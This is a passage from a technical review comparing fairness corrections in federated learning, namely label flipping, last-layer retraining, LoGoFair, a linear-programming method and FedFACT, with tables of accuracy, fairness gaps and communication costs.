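| Last layer only, no fairness term | 0.913, 0.327 | 0.793, 0.152 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.908, 0.207 | 0.797, 0.104 |
| Last layer, fairness term | 0.901, 0.153 | 0.793, 0.140 |
| Last layer, balanced data and fairness term | 0.892, 0.107 | 0.781, 0.026 |

The whole network had a gap of zero on the CelebA training images and 0.499 on the test images. Retraining only the last layer made the model much less able to memorise the training images. But the method Mao and colleagues recommend also balances the data by drawing equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and outcome. On UTKFace, the fairness term alone barely reduced the gap, but combining it with balancing nearly removed the gap.

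Zhou and Goel's algorithm has no balancing step, which may matter for the formula as well as the data. A true or false positive rate has no useful slope, so Mao and colleagues replace the yes-or-no predictions with probabilities. Their term for false positives adds up the probabilities for a group's negative cases and divides by the size of the whole group. The difference between two groups therefore matches the real gap in false positive rates only if both have the same share of negative cases, which balancing guarantees.

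In the heart-trace data described below, 77% of patients over 60 have an abnormal trace, compared with 44% of younger patients. If a model had a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, there would be no gap, but the formula would give a difference of 0.067 and training would adjust the model to reduce it. Zhou and Goel don't specify which smooth version of the rates they used, so their implementation may not have this problem.

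### Results on four datasets

Zhou and Goel divided each of four datasets among four simulated clients, using Dirichlet parameters of 0.5, 5 and 500. Every client used 80% of its records for training and correction, and 20% for testing.

- COMPAS, again with race as the sensitive attribute, has 5,278 records after the removal of everyone who is neither white nor African-American.
- Adult, again with sex as the sensitive attribute, has 44,993 records.
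- PTB-XL has 15,766 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The model predicts whether a trace is normal, and the groups are patients over 60 and everyone else.
- NIH Chest X-Ray has 73,669 images. The model looks for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the sensitive attribute is sex.

The next table gives accuracy, then the equalised odds gap. Both are averages of the clients' local values, weighted by client size. For the two medical datasets, accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however rare the disease is.

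| Dataset and Dirichlet parameter | FedAvg | FairFed | Flipping | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 0.5 | 0.670, 0.418 | 0.674, 0.378 | 0.610, 0.088 | – |
| COMPAS, 5 | 0.670, 0.392 | 0.663, 0.317 | 0.602, 0.086 | – |
| COMPAS, 500 | 0.673, 0.416 | 0.671, 0.414 | 0.603, 0.064 | – |
| Adult, 0.5 | 0.847, 0.193 | 0.833, 0.158 | 0.821, 0.060 | – |
| Adult, 5 | 0.842, 0.164 | 0.842, 0.149 | 0.810, 0.066 | – |
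| Adult, 500 | 0.841, 0.173 | 0.842, 0.159 | 0.810, 0.044 | – |
| Heart traces, 0.5 | 0.790, 0.342 | 0.780, 0.308 | 0.684, 0.044 | 0.803, 0.299 |
| Heart traces, 5 | 0.770, 0.342 | 0.769, 0.358 | 0.648, 0.055 | 0.790, 0.319 |
| Heart traces, 500 | 0.770, 0.345 | 0.772, 0.343 | 0.645, 0.046 | 0.793, 0.319 |
| Chest X-rays, 0.5 | 0.846, 0.061 | 0.840, 0.031 | 0.844, 0.039 | 0.850, 0.037 |
| Chest X-rays, 5 | 0.867, 0.051 | 0.862, 0.031 | 0.864, 0.045 | 0.865, 0.042 |
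| Chest X-rays, 500 | 0.865, 0.067 | 0.865, 0.024 | 0.862, 0.049 | 0.864, 0.061 |

Flipping does best on Adult. With the most uneven split, it removes 69% of the gap and lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, whereas FairFed removes 18% and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points.

On COMPAS and the heart traces, flipping removes 78% to 87% of the gap, but it also removes much of the accuracy the model had gained from training. About 53% of the people in the COMPAS data did not reoffend, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 53% of the time. With nearly identical clients, FedAvg beats that baseline by 14 points and the corrected model by only 7. On the heart traces, the correction removes 37% to 46% of the model's advantage over guessing.

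The type of error matters too. In the heart-trace experiment, a positive prediction means a normal trace, so when the correction turns negatives into positives, some patients with heart disease are told that their trace is normal. A hospital would have to penalize that error much more heavily in the linear program. Zhou and Goel included the medical data to test the method on signals and images, and stress that doctors, lawyers and other stakeholders should decide whether a correction is appropriate at all.

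By contrast, retraining the last layer raised balanced accuracy on the heart traces at every level of heterogeneity but shrank the gap by only 7% to 13%. Zhou and Goel suggest that different hyperparameters might do better. The missing balancing step may also have limited the reduction.

They say fine-tuning improves accuracy because the model fits each client's own population better. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the gain was largest, at 2.3 points, when the clients were practically identical. The extra training may have helped by itself. Retraining the last layer without the fairness term, as Mao and colleagues did, would have separated the two effects.

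Fine-tuning looked much stronger in a preliminary test on COMPAS with a two-layer network and ten random seeds. It brought the gap close to zero at Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 and 1, and also raised accuracy at 0.5. However, a client's data in such a split may contain mostly one outcome. If its retrained model gives everyone the same answer, the gap disappears and accuracy rises, even though the model is useless. Zhou and Goel used ordinary accuracy for COMPAS rather than balanced accuracy, which would have revealed this problem.

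### Why chest X-rays are different

FairFed had the smallest average gap on the chest X-rays at all three levels of heterogeneity, and it lost at most 0.6 points of balanced accuracy. With the most uneven split, its gap was 0.031, compared with 0.039 for flipping and 0.037 for last-layer retraining.

These differences are too small to rank the methods. With nearly identical clients, each client's test set would contain about 300 women and 370 men with effusion. Even a perfectly fair model would show a gap of roughly 0.02 by chance, which is close to FairFed's 0.024. The gaps were also small before correction, at 0.051 to 0.067 for FedAvg, so no method had much to remove.

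Still, flipping removed only 12% to 36% of these gaps, far less than elsewhere. One likely reason is that each client calculated its probabilities from the same images used to train the network. A network that has partly memorised those images makes few mistakes on them, leaving the linear program almost nothing to correct. Mao and colleagues used separate validation images for their last-layer corrections. A client could likewise reserve some records for the correction before federated training, although this would leave fewer for training.

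### Results at individual clients

The averages hide large differences between clients. These are the results on Adult with the most uneven split, again as accuracy and equalised odds gap:

| Client | FedAvg | FairFed | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.804, 0.154 | 0.767, 0.108 | 0.774, 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.739, 0.324 | 0.704, 0.295 | 0.694, 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.925, 0.224 | 0.958, 0.205 | 0.908, 0.068 |
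| 4 | 0.725, 0.171 | 0.625, 0.110 | 0.684, 0.042 |

FairFed has higher average accuracy than flipping only because of client 3, where it is five points more accurate. At clients 1 and 4, flipping is both fairer and more accurate. FairFed gives all clients the same model, and at client 4 that model is ten points less accurate than FedAvg's. When a client corrects only its own copy, the correction can't lower accuracy at other clients.

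Client 2 still has a gap of 0.214 after flipping. The weighted averages for the different methods are consistent with each other only if this client held roughly 2% of the records, or about 900 people. That is probably too few to estimate the rates for high-earning women, who make up less than 4% of the dataset.

On the X-rays, client 2 had a gap of 0.013 under FedAvg with the most uneven split, but its balanced accuracy was 0.577. The gap was small because the model was hardly better than guessing for either women or men. Neither correction raised balanced accuracy, which was 0.573 after flipping and 0.574 after retraining the last layer.

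A correction can also widen the gap on new patients. With a Dirichlet parameter of 5, flipping raised the gap at X-ray client 2 from 0.056 to 0.080. On the heart traces with a parameter of 0.5, retraining the last layer raised the gap at client 2 from 0.369 to 0.407, even though the average gap fell. A client should therefore compare the corrected model with the original on records not used in training or the correction.

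### Training time and message counts

Zhou and Goel simulated all the clients on one machine and added the correction time to the training time. They use "communication rounds" to mean individual messages, counting one each time the server receives a message from a client and one each time a client receives a message from the server.

| Dataset and Dirichlet parameter | FedAvg with flipping | FedAvg with last-layer retraining | FairFed |
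|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 0.5 | 7 s, 324 messages | – | 8 s, 324 messages |
| Adult, all three | 30 s, 164 messages | – | 78 s, 244 messages |
| Heart traces, 0.5 | 356 s, 324 messages | 391 s, 324 messages | 416 s, 164 messages |
| Heart traces, 5 | 154 s, 164 messages | 174 s, 164 messages | 224 s, 164 messages |
| Chest X-rays, 0.5 | 18 min, 52 messages | 22 min, 52 messages | 25 min, 52 messages |

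Flipping added so little time that the rounded totals match FedAvg's. Retraining the last layer added 20 to 35 seconds on the heart traces and four minutes on the X-rays. Real clients would correct their models at the same time and could finish sooner.

With four clients, each global round takes eight messages, four to the server and four back. Zhou and Goel don't state the numbers of rounds, but all the published message counts fit this pattern if every run also includes one extra message per client, perhaps to distribute the first or last model. On Adult, 164 messages would then correspond to 20 global rounds (20 × 8 + 4) and FairFed's 244 to 30. By the same arithmetic, 324 messages would correspond to 40 rounds and 52 to only 6.

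The number of rounds explains only part of the difference in time, because each round also took longer with FairFed than with FedAvg. On Adult, a round took 2.6 seconds with FairFed and 1.5 seconds with FedAvg. On the X-rays, it took 4.2 minutes and 3 minutes. The extra time presumably goes into measuring fairness in every round.

The communication results favour local correction only on Adult, where FairFed used more messages. The counts are equal on COMPAS and the X-rays, and on the most uneven heart-trace split FairFed needed 20 rounds while FedAvg needed 40. FairFed still took longer there because each of its rounds took about 21 seconds, compared with 9 for FedAvg. With slow connections, however, FedAvg's 20 additional exchanges of the whole model might well take more time than it saved in computing.

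In every case, though, clients that already have a trained model can apply either correction without exchanging another message.

### One family of training-time methods

The comparison includes only one family of training-time methods, FairFed. Its main version had a small fairness budget and no local debiasing, so it is unsurprising that its results resemble FedAvg's in many rows.

Zhou and Goel also tested a version of FairFed that transforms the input features to remove their correlation with the sensitive attribute. On Adult with the most uneven split, this version had an accuracy of 0.784 and a gap of 0.199, both worse than FedAvg's. FairFed with local reweighting would have been a stronger baseline, since it did better in Ezzeldin and colleagues' experiments on Adult.

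The experiments also omit FedFB, FCFL and training-time methods that give each client its own model. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *pFedFair* that a fairness constraint on one shared model lowers accuracy needlessly when clients differ, and they propose a personalised version of fair training. Comparing local correction with that method would be more informative, because both can fit the model to each client. The experiments therefore support local correction over lightly tuned FairFed on three of four datasets, but not over training-time correction in general.

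*Fairness Is Not Universal*, a later version of the paper by Zhou and Goel, reports the same accuracies and gaps but leaves out the times and message counts. It draws a more cautious conclusion, calling the two corrections "only partial remedies". The first version emphasised efficiency and "minimal accuracy loss", whereas the later one acknowledges that flipping often lowers accuracy considerably. It mainly argues that clients should be able to choose their own fairness requirements, but the experiments don't test this, since every client used equalised odds and the same sensitive attribute.

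### Local gaps and small groups

Zhou and Goel measured only local fairness gaps, not global fairness. A network can be unfair overall even when each client is fair, though their simulated clients would probably not have shown this problem even if they had measured it.

The published example of an uneven Adult split shows why. (Its column headings are in the wrong order, but the totals show which column is which.) Client 4 has 73% of the high-earning men and 73% of the high-earning women, and at every other client the two shares also differ by less than one percentage point. The same is true of low earners. The split makes clients differ in income but distributes women and men almost identically within each income class. If every client had a local gap of zero, the global equalised odds gap would therefore be below 0.01. Hospitals in segregated cities could have a much larger global gap even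 if their local gaps were all zero.

The same example shows that a correction may depend on very few people. Client 1 has 1,580 training records, but only 41 belong to high-earning women. If five more of these women had received a positive prediction, their true positive rate would be 12 percentage points higher, and the linear program would give different probabilities. If the client added the balancing step to last-layer retraining, it would have only 164 records for retraining, 41 from each of the four combinations of sex and income.

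Zhou and Goel had also planned to include a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, but they dropped it because some clients then had one record or none for certain combinations of group and outcome, so Zhou and Goel couldn't measure those clients' fairness gaps. Their experiments therefore leave out the setting in which a client has the least chance of correcting a model alone.

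## LoGoFair and the minimum-cost method: adjusting scores for local and global fairness

A client that corrects its own copy of a model can't measure the global gap. Post-FFL can close that gap, but only by changing finished decisions at random. The theory behind two methods from 2025 uses predicted probabilities instead, and both methods limit local and global gaps together. In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, Duan and colleagues set out to calculate the smallest loss of accuracy that a given pair of limits requires. In *LoGoFair*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the form of the classifier that achieves this minimum and a procedure for clients to find it together.

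### Why moving a threshold costs less

A score function assigns each person a probability of a positive outcome. The ideal one, called Bayes optimal, gives the true probability for someone with features $x$ in group $a$ at client $c$:

$$\eta(x,a,c) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x,\, A=a,\, C=c)$$

Without fairness limits, the most accurate classifier flags everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Flagging someone with a score of 0.4 is wrong 60% of the time, while not flagging them is wrong 40% of the time, so flagging them adds 0.2 errors on average. In general, changing the decision for someone with score $\eta$ adds $|2\eta - 1|$ errors on average, so changing decisions with scores near 0.5 adds the fewest errors.

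Suppose a hospital has 100 men and 100 women with these true probabilities of being ill:

| Probability | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 60 men and 20 women. It is right for 84% of patients on average and has a demographic parity gap of 0.40. If the hospital can only change finished decisions at random, its best way to close the gap is to withdraw 40 of the men's 60 flags. On average, 80% of the flagged men are ill, so each withdrawal adds a net 0.6 errors, and accuracy falls to 72%.

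If the hospital can use the scores, it can raise the men's threshold to 0.7 and lower the women's to 0.3. It then flags 40 men and 40 women. Only the decisions for the 20 men at 0.6 and the 20 women at 0.4 change, and each change adds 0.2 errors. Accuracy falls to 80%. Both corrections close the gap, but random changes reduce accuracy by 12 percentage points, while the new thresholds reduce it by 4.

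### The best classifier under both limits

LoGoFair looks for the classifier with the lowest error rate whose gap is at most $\delta_c$ at each client $c$ and at most $\delta_g$ across the network. For demographic parity, Zhang and colleagues' theorem leads to a threshold for each group at each client. The classifier flags a person if

$$\eta(x,a,c) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda}{p_a} + \frac{\mu_c}{p_{ac}}\right)$$

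Here $a$ is 1 for men and −1 for women, $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of everyone in the network, and $p_{ac}$ is the share who belong to group $a$ and attend client $c$. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix omits the factor $a/2$, which follows from the general theorem.)

The multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit on the global gap and is the same for every client. Each client also has its own multiplier $\mu_c$, which enforces the limit on its local gap. A multiplier is zero if the classifier would meet that limit without it, and negative if the correction has to favour men instead of women.

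For example, suppose men and women each make up half of the network and $\lambda = 0.05$. At a hospital with $\mu_c = 0$, the thresholds are 0.55 for men and 0.45 for women. At another hospital, $\mu_c = 0.01$, and its male patients make up 10% of the network's people and its female patients 5%. The thresholds there are 0.60 for men and 0.35 for women. The women's threshold moves further than the men's because this hospital has fewer women, so each decision about a woman changes the local gap more.

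Equalised odds needs separate penalties for the gaps in true and false positive rates, but the rule is normally still a threshold on the score. The theorem assumes that no sizeable share of patients has exactly the same score. Adding a little random noise to the scores can break such ties. Without this noise, two patients with identical records at the same hospital get the same decision, which Post-FFL doesn't guarantee.

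A classifier can always meet both limits, for instance by flagging nobody, so the important measure is how much accuracy it keeps. The limits conflict most when the groups attend different hospitals. In the earlier example with two locally fair hospitals, the global equal opportunity gap was 0.6 times the difference between the hospitals' true positive rates.

If both hospitals must stay exactly fair locally, a global limit of 0.06 therefore requires true positive rates within 0.1 of each other. The original rates were 0.9 and 0.5. Hospital 1 would have to miss more ill patients or hospital 2 would have to raise more false alarms, even though both treat their own groups equally. The global limit would require no further changes if both groups' ill patients were spread over the hospitals in the same proportions.

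### Calculating the cost of a pair of limits

Duan and colleagues state the same problem in terms of rates instead of thresholds. Let $z_{ac}^1$ be the share of ill patients in group $a$ at client $c$ whom the corrected model flags, and $z_{ac}^0$ the share of healthy patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged. For equalised odds, the problem is

$$\max_z\ \sum_{a,c,y} p_{ac}^y\, z_{ac}^y$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad |z_{0c}^y - z_{1c}^y| \le \varepsilon_c, \qquad \Big|\sum_c \frac{p_{0c}^y}{p_0^y}\, z_{0c}^y - \sum_c \frac{p_{1c}^y}{p_1^y}\, z_{1c}^y\Big| \le \varepsilon_0, \qquad z_{ac} \in D_{ac}$$

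where $p_{ac}^y$ is the share of all records with outcome $y$ in group $a$ at client $c$, and $p_a^y$ is its total over the clients. The quantity to maximise is accuracy. The first constraint limits the local gaps and the second limits the global gap, for ill and healthy patients alike.

The set $D_{ac}$ contains the pairs of rates that some classifier could achieve for that group at that client. With ideal scores, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 traces the edge of this set. The smallest possible loss in accuracy is then the unadjusted model's accuracy minus the maximum.

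Duan and colleagues solve this problem approximately, because the work needed to trace the edge of $D_{ac}$ grows exponentially with the number of classes. They replace $D_{ac}$ with a smaller region whose corners are the unadjusted model and the constant answers "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy". Each point in this region represents keeping the model's prediction with some probability and otherwise giving one of the two constant answers. For the men in the Post-FFL example, answering "healthy" in 12.5% of cases has the same effect as withdrawing one flag in eight.

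The implemented method therefore makes random changes to finished decisions, much as Post-FFL does, and uses the scores only to produce those decisions. The loss it calculates is an upper limit on the true minimum. For the hospital with 100 men and 100 women, it would calculate a minimum loss of 12 points when 4 are enough. *FedFACT* similarly criticizes the linear program for not reaching the best possible balance, and tests the method as a baseline.

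The exchange with the server also resembles Post-FFL's. For each combination of group and outcome, a client reports the share of its records in that category and the share that are in it and also classified correctly by the model. With two groups and two outcomes, that makes eight numbers. The server solves the linear program and returns target rates, and each client then solves a small system of equations to find its probabilities. Duan and colleagues calculated these shares on separate validation records, 20% of each client's data, whereas Post-FFL used the training records.

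They also tested adding random noise to the frequencies before sending them, to protect people at small clinics. The amount of noise depends on a privacy parameter, and smaller values give stronger protection. On the Adult dataset, a value of 1 raised the global demographic parity gap only from 0.015 to 0.017, while a value of 0.05 raised it to 0.072. Accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 82.0% at every setting. Smaller clients have to add more noise for the same protection, so a network of small clinics would probably see larger gaps.

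Duan and colleagues also measured how different limits affected accuracy on skin-lesion images at five simulated clients. When women made up 40% of the patients at every client, tightening both limits from 0.3 to 0.05 reduced accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value. When the share of women ranged from 10% to 90% across clients, the same change reduced it by 8.1%.

The effect of the global limit matched the two-hospital example. With the local limits fixed at 0.05, tightening the global limit from 0.3 to 0.05 left accuracy at 0.736 when the clients had equal shares of women. When the shares were most unequal, the same change lowered accuracy from 0.719 to 0.701.

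### Finding LoGoFair's prices

LoGoFair finds its prices through repeated exchanges between the clients and the server. For demographic parity, it minimises

$$H(\lambda,\mu) = \sum_{a,c} \mathbb{E}\big[\max(F_{ac},\,0)\big] + \delta_g|\lambda| + \sum_c \delta_c|\mu_c|$$

$$F_{ac} = p_{ac}(2\eta - 1) - a\left(\lambda\,\frac{p_{ac}}{p_a} + \mu_c\right)$$

$F_{ac}$ is the accuracy benefit of flagging a person minus the fairness penalties. The classifier flags the person if $F_{ac}$ is at least zero, which is the same threshold rule as before.

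Minimizing $H$ gives the right $\lambda$ because the slope of $H$ depends on the gap. If the model flags men more often, the slope as $\lambda$ rises from zero equals the limit $\delta_g$ minus the current gap. While the gap exceeds the limit, the slope is negative, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $H$. In the example with 100 men and 100 women and a limit of zero, the slope is −0.40 until $\lambda$ reaches 0.1, where the gap closes. From there to 0.4 the slope is zero, and every $\lambda$ in this range leads to the same decisions. $H$ is also convex, so the search can't get stuck at a point that is lowest only among nearby points.

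Once $\lambda$ is fixed, a client's local gap depends only on its own decisions, so the client can adjust $\mu_c$ without help. But $\lambda$ is global, so the clients have to share it. One round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current $\lambda$ to the clients.
2. Each client takes several steps on its validation records to lower its own part of $H$, adjusting $\mu_c$ and its copy of $\lambda$.
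3. Each client sends the change in $\lambda$ to the server and keeps $\mu_c$.
4. The server adds up the changes and updates $\lambda$.

The function $\max(F_{ac}, 0)$ has a kink at zero, which slows this kind of search, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve.

LoGoFair stores each multiplier as two non-negative numbers, one for each direction of the gap between groups. In every round, a client therefore receives and returns two numbers for demographic parity, or four for equalised odds. At four bytes per number, ten rounds for demographic parity take 80 bytes each way, whereas uploading even a small model once takes several megabytes.

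The clients also have to report some group sizes beforehand. The server needs only the totals of these sizes and of the changes in $\lambda$, so secure aggregation could hide each client's contribution. That isn't possible with Duan and colleagues' linear program.

### Results with limits on both gaps

Duan and colleagues compared their method with four training-time methods on two datasets, Adult and ACSPublicCoverage. They again divided Adult by whether people had a doctorate, and measured demographic parity between the sexes. ACSPublicCoverage comes from US census surveys and has 50 clients, one for each state. The task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance, and they measured equal opportunity between white and non-white people.

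Fair-FATE, one of the baselines, adds momentum to the server's updates so that fairness improves more steadily. EquiFL adds a fairness penalty to each client's loss. The local gap in the table is averaged over the clients, and all figures are averages of five runs.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Local gap | Global gap | Insurance: accuracy | Local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.287 | 0.226 | 77.8% | 0.103 | 0.062 |
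| FCFL | 79.5% | 0.052 | 0.055 | 76.5% | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| FairFed | 78.4% | 0.031 | 0.030 | 76.4% | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| Fair-FATE | 79.7% | 0.041 | 0.037 | 69.9% | 0.077 | 0.049 |
| EquiFL | 77.0% | 0.053 | 0.039 | 76.5% | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| Linear program, both limits | 81.0% | 0.039 | 0.003 | 76.4% | 0.041 | 0.001 |
| Linear program, global limit only | 81.0% | 0.155 | 0.003 | 76.6% | 0.163 | 0.001 |

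On Adult, the linear program was the most accurate of the fair methods and had by far the smallest global gap. On the insurance data, it was about as accurate as FCFL, FairFed and EquiFL, so its only advantage was smaller gaps. Limiting only the global gap on the insurance data raised the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163, so a network that corrects only its overall figures can end up treating groups within states less equally.

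The local limits reduced accuracy much more on the skin images. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 69.4% with both limits, but only to 74.9% with the global limit alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested LoGoFair with five simulated clients on Adult, on the celebrity photographs of CelebA and on ENEM, which has about 1.4 million records from Brazil's university entrance exam. The models predicted high income on Adult, smiling on CelebA and the exam result on ENEM. The sensitive attribute was sex on Adult and race on the other two datasets. The table shows the demographic parity results for the most uneven split, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Each cell gives accuracy, the largest local gap at any client and the global gap.

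| Method | Adult | ENEM | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.8%, 0.192, 0.176 | 72.7%, 0.203, 0.195 | 89.3%, 0.131, 0.144 |
| FedFB | 81.6%, 0.117, 0.077 | 70.9%, 0.163, 0.080 | 87.1%, 0.106, 0.072 |
| FairFed | 80.8%, 0.142, 0.096 | 69.7%, 0.172, 0.100 | 85.6%, 0.116, 0.098 |
| FCFL | 81.7%, 0.083, 0.148 | 70.0%, 0.090, 0.184 | 83.9%, 0.083, 0.137 |
| LoGoFair, both limits | 82.1%, 0.049, 0.020 | 71.1%, 0.028, 0.015 | 87.1%, 0.031, 0.030 |

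LoGoFair had the smallest fairness gaps on all three datasets and was at least as accurate as the baselines. When clients were more similar, it was still the fairest method but not always the most accurate. On ENEM with a Dirichlet parameter of 5, for instance, its accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 71.2% for FedFB.

For equalised odds on Adult, LoGoFair reduced the worst local gap from 0.225 to 0.053 and lost only 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. Zhou and Goel's random flipping lost 2.6 points on Adult and removed a slightly smaller proportion of the average local gap. The two experiments used different models and splits, so they don't isolate the benefit of using scores, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

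On Adult, tightening both equalised odds limits from 0.04 to 0.02 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but tightening them from 0.02 to zero to remove the rest of the gap lowered it by another 3.0 points.

In both papers, local gaps on new records often exceeded the limits. With the limits of 0.01 used in the tables above, the linear program left a local gap of 0.039 on Adult and LoGoFair left one of 0.049. In the linear program's experiment, the doctoral client probably had only about 100 people in its validation data.

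In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) prove for pooled data that, under demographic parity, the possible excess over the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records in the smallest group, so halving it takes about four times as many records. For a local limit, the relevant group is the smallest one at that client. This may also be why LoGoFair's worst local gap on Adult and CelebA grew slightly as Zhang and colleagues divided the same data among up to 50 clients.

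At the most uneven split of Adult, applying both limits in LoGoFair lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than applying one. The Dirichlet split is again a weak test of the conflict between the two limits. Duan and colleagues' division by state is a better test, and adding the local limits to the global one there lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Baselines at different fairness levels

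Neither team tuned the baselines to match its own method's gaps. Duan and colleagues used fixed settings for most baselines, including $\beta = 1$ for FairFed and a penalty weight of 100 for EquiFL on Adult. Zhang and colleagues searched a range of settings for each method, such as four step sizes for FedFB, but the published gaps still differ widely. On Adult, FedFB's global gap was almost four times LoGoFair's.

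A baseline that is both less accurate and less fair at one setting might do better at another, and FedFB probably could. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment with logistic regression on Adult, it reached a global gap of 0.002 and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. LoGoFair, also with logistic regression, had a global gap of 0.0035 and lost 2.0 points when both limits were zero. This comparison isn't direct either, because the splits were different and LoGoFair also had to control local gaps. Still, these results make it hard to conclude that adjusting scores beats a well-tuned training-time method when only global fairness matters.

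Zhang and colleagues set aside half of the training records as the validation data that LoGoFair's correction needed. This put LoGoFair at a disadvantage in the experiments, because the training-time methods could train on all the records.

### Rounds and running time

Duan and colleagues measured the number of rounds and the total time until each method settled:

| Method | Adult: rounds | Seconds | Insurance: rounds | Seconds |
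|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program after FedAvg | about 10 | 18.8 | about 10 | 227.8 |
| FairFed | about 15 | 27.9 | about 15 | 484.8 |
| Fair-FATE | about 12 | 40.6 | about 15 | 563.8 |
| EquiFL | about 30 | 54.3 | about 30 | 852.2 |

FCFL needed more than 1,000 rounds on both datasets, as expected for a method that takes a single step per exchange. The claimed 20% saving in communication is based on 10 rounds against Fair-FATE's 12 on Adult. The 33% saving in computing time is based on 18.8 seconds against FairFed's 27.9.

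On Adult, the method and FairFed both took about 1.9 seconds per round, so the method saved time only by needing fewer rounds. This supports the suspicion that FairFed was slow in the Post-FFL experiments because of how it was programmed. On the insurance data, however, FairFed took longer per round, about 32 seconds compared with 23.

Zhang and colleagues reported no running times for LoGoFair. Accuracy and both fairness gaps settled within ten rounds of the correction on all three datasets. These rounds are in addition to FedAvg's, but in each one the clients exchange only a few numbers and don't retrain the model. On a slow network, most of the time would probably be spent waiting for the slowest client.

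### When the scores are wrong

Both papers assume that the scores are the true probabilities when they claim optimality. Duan and colleagues cite a proof that FedAvg approaches the best model at a rate proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. But even the best model a network can represent may not give the true probabilities, and training may stop before reaching it.

Xian and colleagues analyzed how inaccurate scores affect a correction for demographic parity on pooled data. The correction still closes the gap between groups, because the gap depends only on the share of each group that the model flags, but accuracy can fall. With two possible outcomes, inaccurate scores raise the error rate by at most twice the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities. Scores that are off by 0.05 on average could therefore raise it by up to 10 percentage points.

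Calibration can recover part of this loss. Scores are calibrated within a group if, for example, 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 are ill. Xian and colleagues show that with calibrated scores, their method finds the best fair classifier possible from those scores. If the scores aren't calibrated, a hospital can use labelled records to estimate the actual rate of illness at each score in each group.

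But calibration can't restore information that an undertrained model never learned. Suppose that training at the hospital with 100 men and 100 women stops early, when the model doesn't yet distinguish men whose true probability is 0.9 from those at 0.6. It scores all 60 of these men at 0.8, and all 80 women whose true probability is 0.4 or 0.1 at 0.175. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and the uncorrected model is still right for 84% of patients. But the correction must choose at random among 60 men with the same score, and accuracy falls to 72% instead of 80%. Neither a calibration test nor the model's accuracy before correction would reveal this problem.

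LoGoFair carries a further risk under equalised odds because it estimates true and false positive rates from the scores instead of counting labelled cases. If 100 flagged women have an average score of 0.8 but only 60 of them are ill, LoGoFair estimates 80 true positives. It may then appear to meet the limit when a real gap remains. Duan and colleagues' linear program uses the actual outcomes in the validation data, so poor scores can make its correction lose more accuracy but don't distort its measurement of the gap.

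Federated training adds a difficulty because the ideal score depends on the client, but FedAvg produces one model for all clients. The same X-ray may indicate a higher risk of pneumonia at a hospital whose patients are generally sicker, and a shared model that doesn't take the hospital as an input will underestimate the risk there. Calibrating the scores separately at each hospital would help, but it requires enough labelled records from each group.

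Zhang and colleagues calibrated the scores for each group before applying LoGoFair, but they published no comparison with uncalibrated scores. Duan and colleagues tested neither calibration nor shorter training, and Xian and colleagues left calibration out of their experiments. We therefore do not know how much accuracy these corrections lose when the federated model is poorly trained. Researchers could measure this with little computation by stopping FedAvg after different numbers of rounds and correcting each model with and without calibration.

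## FedFACT: the same fairness limits applied during and after training

*FedFACT* comes closer to a matched test of training-time and post-training correction than most comparisons, which set one team's method against another's, often at different levels of fairness. It solves the same optimisation problem in two ways, once during federated training and once on a finished model. Li Zhang, Zhongxuan Han and colleagues posted the paper in June 2025 and published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference that year. Zhang also led the work on LoGoFair, which the post-training version of FedFACT extends to more than two classes and groups.

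### The shared problem

FedFACT gives each of the $K$ clients its own classifier $h_k$ and looks for the set of classifiers with the fewest errors:

$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_K}\ \Pr(\hat{Y}\neq Y) \quad \text{subject to}\quad |D_g(h)| \le \xi_g, \qquad |D_k(h_k)| \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every client } k$$

Here $D_g$ measures unfairness across the network and $D_k$ measures it at client $k$. For demographic parity, both compare a group's rate of each prediction with the rate for everyone. If a model flags 40% of men and 20% of women, and the groups are the same size, each group is 0.10 away from the overall rate of 30%. A limit of 0.01 would therefore allow a demographic parity gap of 0.02. (The results for two groups seem to use the ordinary gap, since FedAvg's value on Adult is almost the same as in the LoGoFair experiments.)

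Each limit has a multiplier, as in LoGoFair, and the multipliers change what a decision is worth. Without fairness limits, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model flags men too often, FedFACT subtracts a charge for every man flagged and adds a bonus for every woman flagged. For group $a$ at client $k$, the charge or bonus is

$$\frac{\lambda}{p_a} + \frac{\mu_k}{p_{ak}}$$

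where $\lambda$ and $\mu_k$ are the global and local multipliers, and $p_a$ and $p_{ak}$ are the group shares from LoGoFair's formula. With $\lambda = 0.05$, $\mu_k = 0$ and equal numbers of men and women, the amount is 0.1 for both sexes:

| Patient | Reward for "healthy" | Reward for "ill" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 1 | −0.1 |
| Ill man | 0 | 0.9 |
| Healthy woman | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ill woman | 0 | 1.1 |

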